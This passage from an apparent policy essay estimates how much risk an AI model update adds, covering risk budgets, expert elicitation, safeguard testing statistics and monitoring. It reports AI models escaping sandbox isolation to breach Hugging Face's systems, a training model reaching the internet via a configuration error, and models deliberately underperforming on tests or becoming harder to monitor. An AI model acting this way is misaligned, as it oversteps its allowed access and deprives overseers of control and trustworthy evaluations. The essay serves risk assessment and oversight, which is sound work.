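At OpenAI's pace of five major updates a year for GPT-4o, this would take three years. The ceiling on total risk would not take effect until the fifteenth update, after the first fourteen had raised the total to 0.0094. The lowest band has the same weakness. A hundred small changes of 0.00009 each would add 0.009, and the developer might never have calculated the total because no single change seemed to require it.

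A cumulative budget prevents this by limiting the sum of all increases since a fixed starting point. If the budget were 0.002, the developer could make three of the updates, which would use 0.0018. The fourth would bring the sum to 0.0024, so the developer would have to reduce its risk first, redesign it or abandon it. Total risk would stop at 0.0028 instead of climbing to 0.01.

Changes that lower the risk could restore part of the budget, but only if the evidence for the reduction is as good as the evidence for the increases. The budget shouldn't renew automatically, because a new allowance of 0.002 every year could raise the total risk from 0.001 to 0.011 in five years. Each renewal should be decided by someone who has looked at the total and can refuse. Risk can also rise without any change by the developer, so the total needs to be tracked while the model is deployed.

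A budget would also make teams within a company compete for the remaining allowance. Managers would have to choose the updates that offer the most for the risk they add, a choice nobody has to make without a budget. Developers may dislike this at first.

### Who should set the limits

Developers currently set most of these limits themselves. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that the EU Code makes them fix their criteria in advance, so they can't adjust them to suit a particular release. The criteria can still be weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The 65 criteria cover much more than limits, but the low scores give little reason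 to let companies choose their own limits.

Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives, because most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. Jackson and colleagues add that these people did not choose the risk and have little control over it, so public pressure may take a long time to change a company's standards. Risks also add up across developers. If ten developers each kept their total just below 0.01 severe events a year, the public could face almost 0.1 a year, or about one a decade. Only a body that sees the whole industry can set a combined limit and divide it among developers.

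Regulators often know less than developers about the models and how people use them, although governments have better intelligence about attackers. Touzet and colleagues outline a possible system in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the risk models, and regulators compare the results with limits set beforehand. They leave the choice of limits to democratic debate. Until such a system exists, a developer could at least have its board set the limits and prevent the team that wants an update from changing them.

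### How benefits count

A technology's benefits are relevant when someone sets a limit on its risk. Society might reasonably accept more risk from a technology that speeds up medical research than from one that improves advertisements. But once the limit is set, letting each team argue that its update is valuable enough to exceed it would defeat the limit's purpose.

Comparing benefits with deaths is difficult even in older industries. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators used aviation to derive an acceptable ratio of benefit to risk, with company revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied that ratio to shipping. Revenue is a poor measure of AI's benefits because it may not reflect the value of a scientific advance.

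Under the illustrative bands, benefits would not normally justify approving a change in the highest band. In the middle band, they could determine whether an increase in risk is worth part of the budget. The reviewer should count only what B offers beyond A, since users already have A. Some benefits may reduce severe events, for example when B helps defenders find and repair software flaws. The developer can subtract these reductions from the added risk if the evidence for them is as strong as it would need to be for a harm.

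### Whether deliberate attacks have frequencies

All these limits assume that an analyst can predict how often attacks will happen. But attackers adapt, and one group's decision to attack could matter more than any average, so a critic might say that "0.001 severe events a year" doesn't describe anything real.

Jackson and colleagues treat the probabilities in their networks as structured expert judgments about plausible ranges rather than frequencies measured from past events. A probability of 0.001 then expresses how strongly informed people expect an attack, given what they know. Such a figure can still be useful, because to produce it experts have to say what would need to happen for an attack to succeed. Koessler and colleagues describe dividing a biological attack into steps and asking different experts about each one, which also makes it harder for a company to steer the final number.

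This criticism applies less to comparisons between versions than to totals, but the bands need an absolute figure. Suppose B raises the risk by 50%. With a base risk of 0.001, the increase is 0.0005, which falls in the middle band. With a base risk of 0.004, the increase is 0.002, which falls in the highest. A more capable model may also attract more attackers, which would make the 50% too low.

A developer therefore needs some limits that don't depend on how often people attack. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine probabilities with firm requirements for unacceptable events. AI developers can't yet offer the same guarantees, because nobody fully understands how their models work inside, but they can still adopt firm rules about things they can test. For example, a developer could refuse to release B if testers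 find one method that reliably gets past every safeguard against biological weapons, however low the estimated yearly risk.

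## Estimating how much risk a change adds

To place version B in one of the illustrative bands, a reviewer needs an estimate of the yearly risk under A and another under B. Nobody can observe either figure directly, so the reviewer has to build both from smaller quantities that people can count, test or at least argue about. The procedure has six steps:

1. List the routes by which the model could contribute to a severe event.
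2. For each route, find the factors that the change affects.
3. Estimate those factors for both versions, using the same tests and the same limits on the testers' effort.
4. Calculate the yearly risk under each version.
5. Subtract the base risk from the risk after the change.
6. Vary the most doubtful assumptions and see whether the change moves into a different band.

### Finding the routes to harm

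Both estimates leave out the risk from any route missing from the list, however dangerous it is. For version B, the list might include a person using the public chatbot to plan a biological attack, a criminal group using the programming interface to write malicious software, and the model itself doing something harmful during a long task. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) advises companies to describe cyberattacks as kill chains, the stages an attacker has to complete in sequence. Companies should update these descriptions regularly, because new kinds of attack appear and the balance between attackers and defenders shifts.

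*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) offers a more systematic way to draw up the list. Assessors start from aspects of the system, such as its capabilities, domain knowledge and affordances, and consider what harm each could lead to. They then trace the chain of causes forwards from the aspect and backwards from the harm. For an update, a reviewer could begin with the aspects in which B differs from A and check whether any of them creates a path to harm that A lacked.

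Wisakanto and colleagues explain why analysts can't apply the method used for reactors to AI unchanged. That method combines the known failure rates of separate parts, such as the generators, transformers and breakers in a power grid. A neural network has no separate parts with known failure rates, developers keep changing it, and it may fail in ways the analysis didn't include. The researchers therefore ask assessors to place likelihood and severity in broad bands, often a factor of ten wide, and to write down the evidence and assumptions behind each choice.

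Bands that wide suit a first survey of the dangers but are too coarse for comparing two similar versions. If version A's risk were 0.002 severe events a year and version B's were 0.008, both would fall in the band from 0.001 to 0.01, and the assessor would record no change even though the risk had quadrupled.

### Versions A and B in numbers

The illustrative example covers one route, in which a person uses the public product to seek help with a large-scale attack. Three layers protect against this: the model's refusals, the classifiers and account monitoring. The risk equals five factors multiplied together.

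| Factor | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 200 | 200 |
| Miss rate of refusals | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Miss rate of classifiers | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Miss rate of account monitoring | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Chance that an attempt passing all three causes a severe event | 0.005 | 0.008 |

Version A: 200 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.005 = 0.001

Version B: 200 × 0.25 × 0.02 × 0.20 × 0.008 = 0.0016

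Under A, 20 of the 200 attempts each year get past the refusals, and 1 of those gets past the classifiers. Account monitoring misses one in five of these, so an attempt passes all three layers about once every five years. One in 200 such attempts causes a severe event, which gives a risk of 0.001 a year. Under B, 50 attempts get past the weaker refusals, but the better classifier still lets through 1. The same number of attempts passes all three layers, but B's help is more useful to those attackers, so the risk rises to 0.0016 a year.

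The incremental risk is 0.0006, which falls in the middle band. The total risk of 0.0016 is well under that band's ceiling of 0.01, so the developer may go on to the other checks. Multiplying the miss rates is correct only if each rate applies to the attempts that reach its layer. The developer needs a separate test for whether the layers fail together.

Under the NRC's rule on packages, the developer would also have to estimate what each part of the update does. Starting from version A and changing one thing at a time gives these results:

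- Weaker refusals alone would raise the risk from 0.001 to 0.0025, an increase of 0.0015.
- The better classifier alone would lower it to 0.0004, a decrease of 0.0006.
- Greater capability alone would raise it to 0.0016, an increase of 0.0006.

These three changes add up to 0.0015, not 0.0006, because the factors multiply. A better classifier removes more risk when more harmful requests reach it. The ratios do combine exactly, since 2.5 (refusals) × 0.4 (classifier) × 1.6 (capability) = 1.6. The first result also shows that B's refusals would put the update in the highest band if the new classifier were not ready in time.

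The order of release matters too. If the developer had already added the new classifier to A, the base risk would be 0.0004 and moving to B would add 0.0012, which is in the highest band, even though users would end up with the same product. A developer could therefore be tempted to hold back a better safeguard until it had a riskier model to release at the same time. A cumulative budget counted from the original version A reduces this temptation, because either order uses 0.0006 of the budget.

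### How errors change the answer

Of the five factors, the developer probably knows least about the number of serious attempts. If it were 2,000 a year instead of 200, A's risk would be 0.01 and B's would be 0.016. B would still be 1.6 times as risky as A, but the increment would be 0.006, far into the highest band. An error that multiplies both versions' risks by the same factor also multiplies the increment by that factor, but leaves the ratio unchanged.

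| Assumption changed | Risk under A | Risk under B | Ratio | Increment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.0016 | 1.6 | 0.0006 |
| 2,000 attempts under both | 0.01 | 0.016 | 1.6 | 0.006 |
| Monitoring misses 40% under both | 0.002 | 0.0032 | 1.6 | 0.0012 |
| B's classifier misses 3% | 0.001 | 0.0024 | 2.4 | 0.0014 |
| B's classifier misses 1% | 0.001 | 0.0008 | 0.8 | −0.0002 |
| B attracts 300 attempts, A 200 | 0.001 | 0.0024 | 2.4 | 0.0014 |

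Errors about only one version are more dangerous, because they change the ratio as well. If B's new classifier misses 3% of harmful requests instead of 2%, the update moves into the highest band, whereas at 1% the update makes the service safer. The developer would need a very large number of test requests to tell such small rates apart. If B attracted 300 attempts a year instead of 200, the effect would be the same as a 3% miss rate.

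It often helps to work backwards from the limits of the band. If the other factors stay the same, the update remains in the middle band with anywhere from about 34 to 333 serious attempts a year, so the reviewer only has to show that the true number is in that range, not that it is 200. The update reaches the top of the band if the classifier's miss rate is 2.5%. That leaves little room for error, so a reviewer with limited time and resources should put more of them into testing the classifier than into refining the other figures.

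### A method for estimating the factors

In December 2025, the research group SaferAI published *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues), which describes how to estimate figures like these by combining records of past attacks, capability test scores and expert judgment.

The team begins by choosing scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. For cyberattacks, standard lists would give 560 combinations, so the team keeps a smaller, plausible set that covers the main ways AI could help attackers. The risk in each scenario is the product of four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. Separating attackers from attempts matters because AI can both draw in new attackers and speed up existing ones.

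The team next uses statistics and accounts of past incidents to estimate a baseline, which is the risk if attackers got no real help from AI. A specialist then checks the figures. To test this check, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three.

To estimate how much AI changes each factor, the team needs an indicator that anyone can measure on a new model. It uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. It prefers benchmarks that researchers accept as meaningful, that resemble the relevant step of the attack, and on which the best models still score well below the maximum. The team ranks the tasks by difficulty and picks about five. For each one, it asks experts to estimate the factor's value if attackers had a model that reliably solved that task and all easier ones but usually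 failed at harder ones.

Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the true value lies between those two. The experts then discuss their answers and revise them individually. The process can take up to a month of part-time work for a single scenario, from people who know both AI and the relevant field.

The last step is Monte Carlo simulation, which calculates the result many times with randomly chosen inputs. For each calculation, the computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range the expert considered plausible, and multiplies the values. The results form a distribution that shows the average risk and how likely the risk is to exceed a given limit. Like Jackson and colleagues, the SaferAI team links the factors with a Bayesian network.

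For a change review, the reviewer would run the simulation with A's test scores and again with B's, since the base risk is the risk under A, not the risk in a world without AI. Each draw should use the same value for any factor the two versions share. Suppose experts disagree about whether there are 20 or 2,000 serious attempts a year, and the simulation picks either figure with equal probability. If it picks separately for A and B, a quarter of the draws will combine 2,000 attempts under A with 20 under B, which makes B look far safer. If it picks once for both, B is 1.6 times as risky in every draw. The average increment is 0.003 either way, but only the shared draws show that the experts agree on the direction of the change.

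### Nine kinds of cyberattack

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine scenarios. The attackers range from amateurs who divert invoice payments to the espionage unit of a leading state, and include ransomware gangs and saboteurs of power grids. The team measured risk as expected yearly losses in dollars. They divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers try to do. As indicators, they used Cybench, which has 40 tasks like those in hacking contests, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws.

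Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make 50 estimates in each of two rounds, one for every combination of ten factors and five levels of difficulty. For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 make the estimates while playing five different cybersecurity specialists. One human expert checked the model's estimates for implausible values.

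In seven of the nine scenarios, estimated losses were higher when attackers had the best AI available at the time. The increase was largest for amateur phishing, where the simulated specialists thought AI could already write personalized messages and research victims. Estimated losses were higher still for a hypothetical model that could solve every task in both benchmarks. Depending on the scenario, losses rose because AI brought in more attackers, made attacks more likely to succeed, or made them more costly.

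Estimated losses fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms. The simulated specialists thought that current AI tools would partly hinder such attackers. They also tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline had. If a baseline includes a small chance of enormous losses, leaving out that chance lowers the average even when nothing else has changed. A reviewer who used different methods to estimate A's risk and B's could produce a false reduction in the same way.

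The simulated specialists' probability estimates were close to the human experts', differing by less than 6% on average and never by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were often lower, by as much as 70%. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied, so if two quantities are each estimated 70% lower, the total is 91% lower. For the ransomware scenario as a whole, the human experts estimated a much larger increase in risk than the simulated specialists did, in places more than ten times as large.

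The human experts also disagreed with one another, mostly about quantities, and they disagreed more on harder benchmark tasks. A few very high estimates pulled their average for ransomware risk above the middle half of the simulated results. Ideally, experts would give wider ranges when their estimates were far from everyone else's. Some did, but for others the width of the range had almost no relation to that distance, so their stated confidence was a poor guide. One expert gave the same estimate for every task, regardless of difficulty.

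Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, which they consider more useful for comparisons, such as which risks to tackle first. The numbers are therefore better suited to reviewing a change than to checking total risk against a cap. However, their cyber models assume that attackers have full access to the AI's capabilities, so without adjustment they would reflect version B's greater skill but not its weaker refusals or better classifier. The team suggests multiplying by the probability that an attacker gets past the safeguards, as the example does with its three miss rates.

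An uplift study estimates the last factor in the example more directly by comparing people who have AI help with people who don't. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reports that novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. The difference was not statistically significant, and detecting the smaller gap between two versions of a model would take many more participants. Half of the people with AI encountered refusals, so a reviewer who used such results for the chance of success and then multiplied by the miss rate of refusals would count the refusals twice.

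### Measuring safeguards in attackers' time

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) replaces miss rates with a measure of how much of an attacker's time the safeguards use up. Its example concerns novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. A reviewer needs a definition like this before estimating the number of "serious attempts".

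Experts first write a set of harmful requests that covers the route to harm. The developer then pays a red team to attack its safeguards by trying to get these requests answered, and records how many each tester gets answered and how long that takes. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. Account bans would keep interrupting the testers, so the developer tells them when it would have banned them but leaves their accounts open. For each of these bans, it adds to the tester's time the time needed to get a new account, which a separate team has measured.

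The developer combines these times with estimates of how long novices would persist and how their chance of success grows with the time they have. In a simplified, invented example, 100 novices make an attempt each year, of whom 90 spend three months on it and 10 spend a year.

- Without the AI assistant, only the 10 persistent novices have any chance, and theirs is 1 in 10,000. The existing risk is 10 × 0.0001 = 0.001 severe events a year.
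- With the assistant but no safeguards, the chance is 1 in 10,000 after three months and 1 in 1,000 after a year. The risk is 90 × 0.0001 + 10 × 0.001 = 0.019.
- With safeguards that take three months to get past, the 90 run out of time. The other 10 have nine months left, which gives them a chance of 1 in 2,000. The risk is 10 × 0.0005 = 0.005.

The assistant with its safeguards therefore adds 0.005 − 0.001 = 0.004. To review an update, the developer would do the calculation for both versions and subtract one result from the other. The existing risk then drops out:

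(risk under B − existing risk) − (risk under A − existing risk) = risk under B − risk under A

The developer still has to estimate the novices' chances of success separately for each version. Graders compare each answer with what the same model would say without safeguards, so an answer from B that scores 0.5 may be more useful than an answer from A with the same score. If the developer reused A's chances of success, it would miss B's gain in capability.

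Clymer and colleagues build their safety case around the claim that the assistant keeps expected harm below a set threshold. They argue that the assistant can't cause this kind of harm except by helping novices along the route the developer studied, that the risk along that route stays below the threshold if the developer follows its procedures, and that the safeguards stay in place and keep working. The developer needs time to react to a new attack (one month in the example), so its estimate must also cover the risk a month ahead, even if the safeguards suddenly stopped working.

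An update can undermine any part of this argument. A new tool might open another route, and weaker refusals might raise the risk along the known route. The developer in the paper is hypothetical, so the example shows how to build an estimate but does not provide evidence about the risk of a real model.

### Objections to the estimates

How useful it is to compare two such uncertain estimates depends on where the uncertainty lies. When experts disagree tenfold about the number of attackers, the totals and the increment both vary tenfold, but the ratio between the versions doesn't change. Disagreement about what the update changes is more serious. Suppose half the experts think B raises the chance of success from 0.005 to 0.008, and the others think it makes no difference. The increment is then either 0.0006 or zero. Asking the experts again is unlikely to settle the matter, so the developer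 needs a better test of how much B changes the chance of success.

Missing routes are a form of what the NRC calls completeness uncertainty. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they can't have included every path to a successful attack, but for simplicity they assume the missing ones add no risk. They also favor scenarios with historical precedent over new kinds of attack. Leaving out routes makes the total too low but, as with reactors, distorts the difference only if the change affects a missing route. For example, an unlisted route that adds 0.009 under both versions would leave B's increment at 0.0006 but raise its total to 0.0106, over the ceiling for the middle band. If B instead opened a new route that added 0.0005, the true increment would be 0.0011, putting the update in the highest band. The reviewer should therefore search hardest for routes that the update creates, even if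 the list of older ones is incomplete.

Tests may also miss some of what a model can do, either because the testers made too little effort or because the model deliberately underperformed. Murray and colleagues warn that this would lower the estimates in every scenario at once. If the tests understate the risk of both versions by the same factor, the totals and the increment are too low but the ratio is right. If B is better than A at recognizing tests, even the estimated direction of the change could be wrong.

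Saturated benchmarks, on which models already score close to the maximum, are worse for estimating the increment in risk than for estimating the total. A full score still gives a minimum for the total, because the model can do at least what the test requires. But if A and B both solve every task, their scores are the same however much better B has become. In the example, a reviewer who relied on that test would put the chance of success at 0.005 for both versions and the increment at zero.

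The SaferAI team chose its benchmarks partly to avoid this problem. In October 2025, it reported that the best models solved 55% of the tasks on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. More capable models have come out since, so those benchmarks may no longer distinguish one version from the next. When both versions reach the top of a test, the reviewer should record the difference as unknown and either look for harder tasks or have experts compare the versions' work on a long project.

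## Finding evidence when a new version has no operating history

Most of the figures in an estimate of version B's risk have to come from tests, because nobody has used B yet. Even a few years of ordinary use wouldn't provide enough evidence about severe events. Showing with 95% confidence that they happen less than once in 1,000 years would take about 3,000 years of operation without one. A developer therefore has to base its case on smaller, more frequent events.

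### The rule of three

Suppose severe events occur independently of one another at a constant rate of λ a year. The chance of seeing none in T years is then e^(−λT). A developer that has seen none can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would have produced such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The record needed to rule out a rate of λ is therefore:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln 20 ÷ λ ≈ 3 ÷ λ

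For a rate of 0.001 a year, T is about 3,000 years. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If version A has run for two years without a severe event, the developer can rule out only rates above about 1.5 a year, which is 1,500 times A's illustrative base risk.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) applied the same model at NASA to systems such as aircraft controls. Their example is a system allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. A single copy would run for more than 1.1 million years, on average, before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running together would take 114 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined the same difficulty in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international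 safety standard IEC 61508 also acknowledges it.

Fixing each failure and extrapolating from the improvement can still require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experiment in which programmers removed a program's bugs one at a time. The program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft standard after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Patching jailbreaks has the same problem. Each patch changes the system slightly, so strictly speaking, the count of failure-free tests starts again.

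### What tests of the layers can show

Butler and Finelli found one exception. If a system rarely receives inputs and testers can supply them quickly, a short test can cover a long period of operation. In their example, with one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, the expected test time falls to 16 days. They set such systems aside because aircraft controls receive many inputs every second, but AI misuse is closer to the exception. The illustrative service gets 200 serious misuse attempts a year, and testers can make that many in a few days.

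Testers can't let an attack run to its end, so they can measure how often attempts get past the layers but not how often the successful ones would cause a severe event. The rule of three can bound the layers' miss rate if testers count attempts instead of years. If the miss rate is p, the chance of n attempts without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to about 0.05 when p = 2% and n = 149, so 149 attempts without a miss would show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 2%.

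To compare two versions, the number of attempts needed for each is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

In a two-sided test, the factor of 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The table shows these methods applied to the example.

| What the developer wants to show | Attempts needed |
|---|---|
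| A miss rate under 2%, with no misses in the test | 149 |
| A miss rate under 2%, with one miss in the test | 236 |
| A difference between refusals that miss 10% and 25% | About 97 per version |
| A difference between classifiers that miss 5% and 2% | About 585 per version |
| A miss rate under 2.5%, when the true rate is 2% | About 5,600 |

The last row matters because B leaves the middle acceptance band if its classifier misses 2.5% of attempts. A test that allows no misses in 149 attempts requires less testing, but only a much better classifier is likely to pass it. A classifier that misses 2% of attempts would pass 5% of the time. To have an 80% chance of passing, it would need a true miss rate of about 0.15%.

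These figures count only attempts that reach the layer. Since A's refusals stop 90% of attempts, testers would have to make about 5,850 for 585 to reach its classifier. They could save effort by sending harmful messages straight to the classifier, but the attempts that get past the refusals are probably better disguised, and the classifier may miss more of those.

### Whether test attempts resemble real ones

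The arithmetic assumes that the test attempts are independent and resemble what real attackers will do. Engineers can often defend this kind of assumption for a reactor's protection system. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* reports that the software-based system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant, was required to have at most one failure in 1,000 demands. About 3,000 failure-free tests would support the claim that it meets this requirement, if the tests resembled the conditions in which the reactor needs to shut down. The assumption is harder to defend for an AI model because attackers can look for whatever the testers missed.

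Even in a careful test, the attempts may not be independent. If 150 attempts consist of 15 methods, each reworded ten times, and all rewordings of a method succeed or fail together, the developer has only 15 independent results. If all 15 methods fail, that supports a miss rate under 18%, whereas 150 independent failures would support a rate under 2%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that an assessor can include doubts about independence in the calculation instead of assuming it.

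Making a test larger doesn't help if its mix of attempts is unrepresentative. Say a classifier misses 1% of crude attempts and 30% of skilled ones. If 10% of the test attempts are skilled, the measured miss rate is 3.9%. If half the real attempts are skilled, the true miss rate is 15.5%, and testing 10,000 more attempts in the original proportions would only make the developer more confident in the wrong figure. If the developer reports the miss rate separately for each kind of attacker, the reviewer can calculate the overall rate for different mixtures.

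### How far version A's record counts

Regulators often accept a new product partly because an older one has worked well. The FDA, for example, can clear a medical device that is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) calculates how much of an old system's record a cautious assessor may carry over to its replacement.

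The assessor states how confident they are in the old system's failure rate and in the new system being no worse. In one example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 uses and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. The new system then completes a number of tests without failing. Many detailed sets of beliefs are compatible with the assessor's two statements, and the method uses the one that gives the new system the highest expected failure rate.

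| Failure-free tests of the new system | Worst-case expected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11% |
| 10 | 0.51% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% |

Before any tests, the assessor's doubts of 1% and 10% allow an 11% chance that the new system always fails. Ten successful tests rule out most of that possibility. But more tests can't bring the result below 0.1%, because the assessor never claimed that the old system was better than that. A lower figure requires evidence that the old system may be much better, for instance that it might contain no faults, which no AI developer could claim about its safeguards.

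Littlewood and colleagues also warn against taking everything known about the old system's failure rate as the starting point for the new one and then updating it with the new test results. This shortcut looks careful, but it is too optimistic even if the new system is certainly no worse than the old one. In one of their examples, after 100,000 failure-free tests, the cautious method gives an expected failure rate of 26 in 1 million, while the shortcut would give about 9 in 1 million. Successful tests rule out the new system being bad, but they don't show that it improves on an old system that was already very good.

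Several of the method's assumptions fail for a retrained model:

- The old and new systems should do the same job in the same conditions. B can do things that A can't, so people will ask it for different things, and it may attract different attackers.
- The assessor needs good reason to think that the new system is no worse. Reviewers already know that B's refusals are worse. Retraining can also change behavior that nobody meant to change, whereas a programmer fixing a bug usually alters a small part of the code.
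- The tests should be independent and representative, which is hard to achieve against attackers who adapt.
- Someone has to know how often the old system failed. Developers may never learn of some of the attempts that A's safeguards missed.

An operating record is still useful for parts of the system that stay the same. If account monitoring doesn't change, its history under A is evidence about B, though B's users may behave differently. Littlewood and colleagues suggest that adding a check to an existing system gives good reason to be confident that the new system is no worse. B's developer could use this by running the old classifier alongside the new one and blocking whatever either flags. On the same messages, the pair would catch everything the old classifier would have caught, but it would also block more legitimate requests.

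Unchanged parts also need to be checked against their new surroundings. Littlewood and colleagues recall that engineers reused a navigation unit from the Ariane 4 rocket in Ariane 5, wrongly believing that the new rocket would place no greater demands on it. Similarly, a classifier that worked well with A could do worse with B if B phrases dangerous information in ways the classifier's training didn't cover.

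### Testing both versions on the same requests

Sending the same requests to both versions makes a comparison more efficient because differences between requests no longer obscure differences between versions. In an invented test of 200 harmful requests, both versions answer 15, A alone answers 5 and B alone answers 35. A's miss rate is 10% and B's is 25%, and the evidence that they differ comes from the 40 requests that only one version answers. With this much overlap, about 68 shared requests would be enough to detect the difference, instead of 97 separate ones for each version. For the classifiers, if 1.5% of attempts got past both, the number of attempts needed would fall from 585 to about 350.

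The choice of requests can favor one version. If the requests are jailbreaks that worked against A, the developer has probably trained B to resist them, and B will look safer than it is. Testers therefore need to spend equal time looking for new attacks on each version, then try every attack they find on both. They should also repeat each request several times, since a model may refuse it once and answer it the next time.

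### Replaying recorded conversations

Records of real use contain more varied requests than a test team could write. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes taking real conversations, removing identifying details and having different models continue them from the same point. When the recorded task involves tools, a separate language model imitates the tools' responses, using the recorded responses and a saved copy of the files. This lets the new model take steps the original didn't.

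This works well for common behavior, but serious misuse is so rare that a random sample would contain almost none of it. If the illustrative service handled 1 billion conversations a year, a random sample of 1 million would include, on average, 0.2 of the 200 serious attempts. The developer could instead choose conversations that A's safeguards flagged, but that would leave out the attempts they missed.

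Random checks of unflagged activity can help fill this gap. OpenAI's first monitoring layer consists of small programs that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the company sends 5% of the activity that this layer doesn't flag for further review. If this sample contained 4 genuine cases, the layer would probably have missed about 80 in total. If the sample contained none, the layer could still have missed up to 58, at 95% confidence. Both figures assume that the further review catches every case in the sample, so the true number could be higher.

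Replays have other limits. A person talking to B would have replied differently, and the recorded conversation already contains A's earlier answers. If A refused at the start, for example, B may keep refusing because A did. Replaying some conversations from the first message avoids this, but a simulated user then has to write the replies.

### OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face incident

A developer can also replay a known incident to test whether its current safeguards would have stopped it. In July 2026, OpenAI was running internal tests of its models' hacking ability, with reduced safeguards, when the models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes most of this to a research model that only OpenAI's staff could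 use.

OpenAI had not turned on its monitors for misaligned behavior during those tests. It later expanded the monitoring system, described in its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), and replayed the recorded activity through it. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reported that, in the replay, the expanded system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the models first escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this would have given its staff time to intervene.

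The result is encouraging, but it is OpenAI's own reconstruction. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a news report in Spanish, notes that nobody has published an independent check. OpenAI also already knew what had happened when it expanded its monitors. A fairer test would use incidents that the people building the monitors had never seen.

The replay doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the newer monitors. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes an earlier OpenAI statement that the monitoring OpenAI already used elsewhere would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. By OpenAI's account, then, the main failure was that nobody had turned on that monitoring for those tests. For version B, a reviewer should check which activity the monitors cover as well as how quickly they respond.

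An early alert also helps only if someone acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a security tool had flagged suspicious activity on June 27. Staff traced it to the agents' improvised message board but decided not to stop the evaluation. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Replaying the logs can't test whether staff would follow this rule.

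A later incident tested the system in real use. In September, a model in training exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. Business Today reported that OpenAI's monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This is stronger evidence than the replay because the monitors had to detect new behavior as it happened. But it is only one case, and one that the monitors caught.

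Monitors that work on one model may not work on the next. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is significantly harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If B is similarly harder to monitor than A, replaying A's incidents will overstate how well the monitors would work on B. The developer should also put B in the situations that led to those incidents and see what it does.

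### Near misses

A near miss is an incident in which at least one layer fails but nothing severe happens. Near misses are useful because they are more common than severe events and involve real behavior. In the illustrative figures for A, about 20 attempts a year get past the refusals and one gets past the classifiers, while a severe event happens once in 1,000 years.

A reviewer can weight each near miss by the chance that it would have ended in a severe event. Under A, an attempt that gets past only the refusals has a 5% chance of passing the classifiers, a 20% chance of then passing account monitoring, and a 0.5% chance of then causing a severe event, so its overall chance of causing one is 1 in 20,000. For an attempt that has also passed the classifiers, the chance is 1 in 1,000, so it counts 20 times as much. These weights depend on the same estimates as the risk model, so near misses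 mainly test how often the early layers fail.

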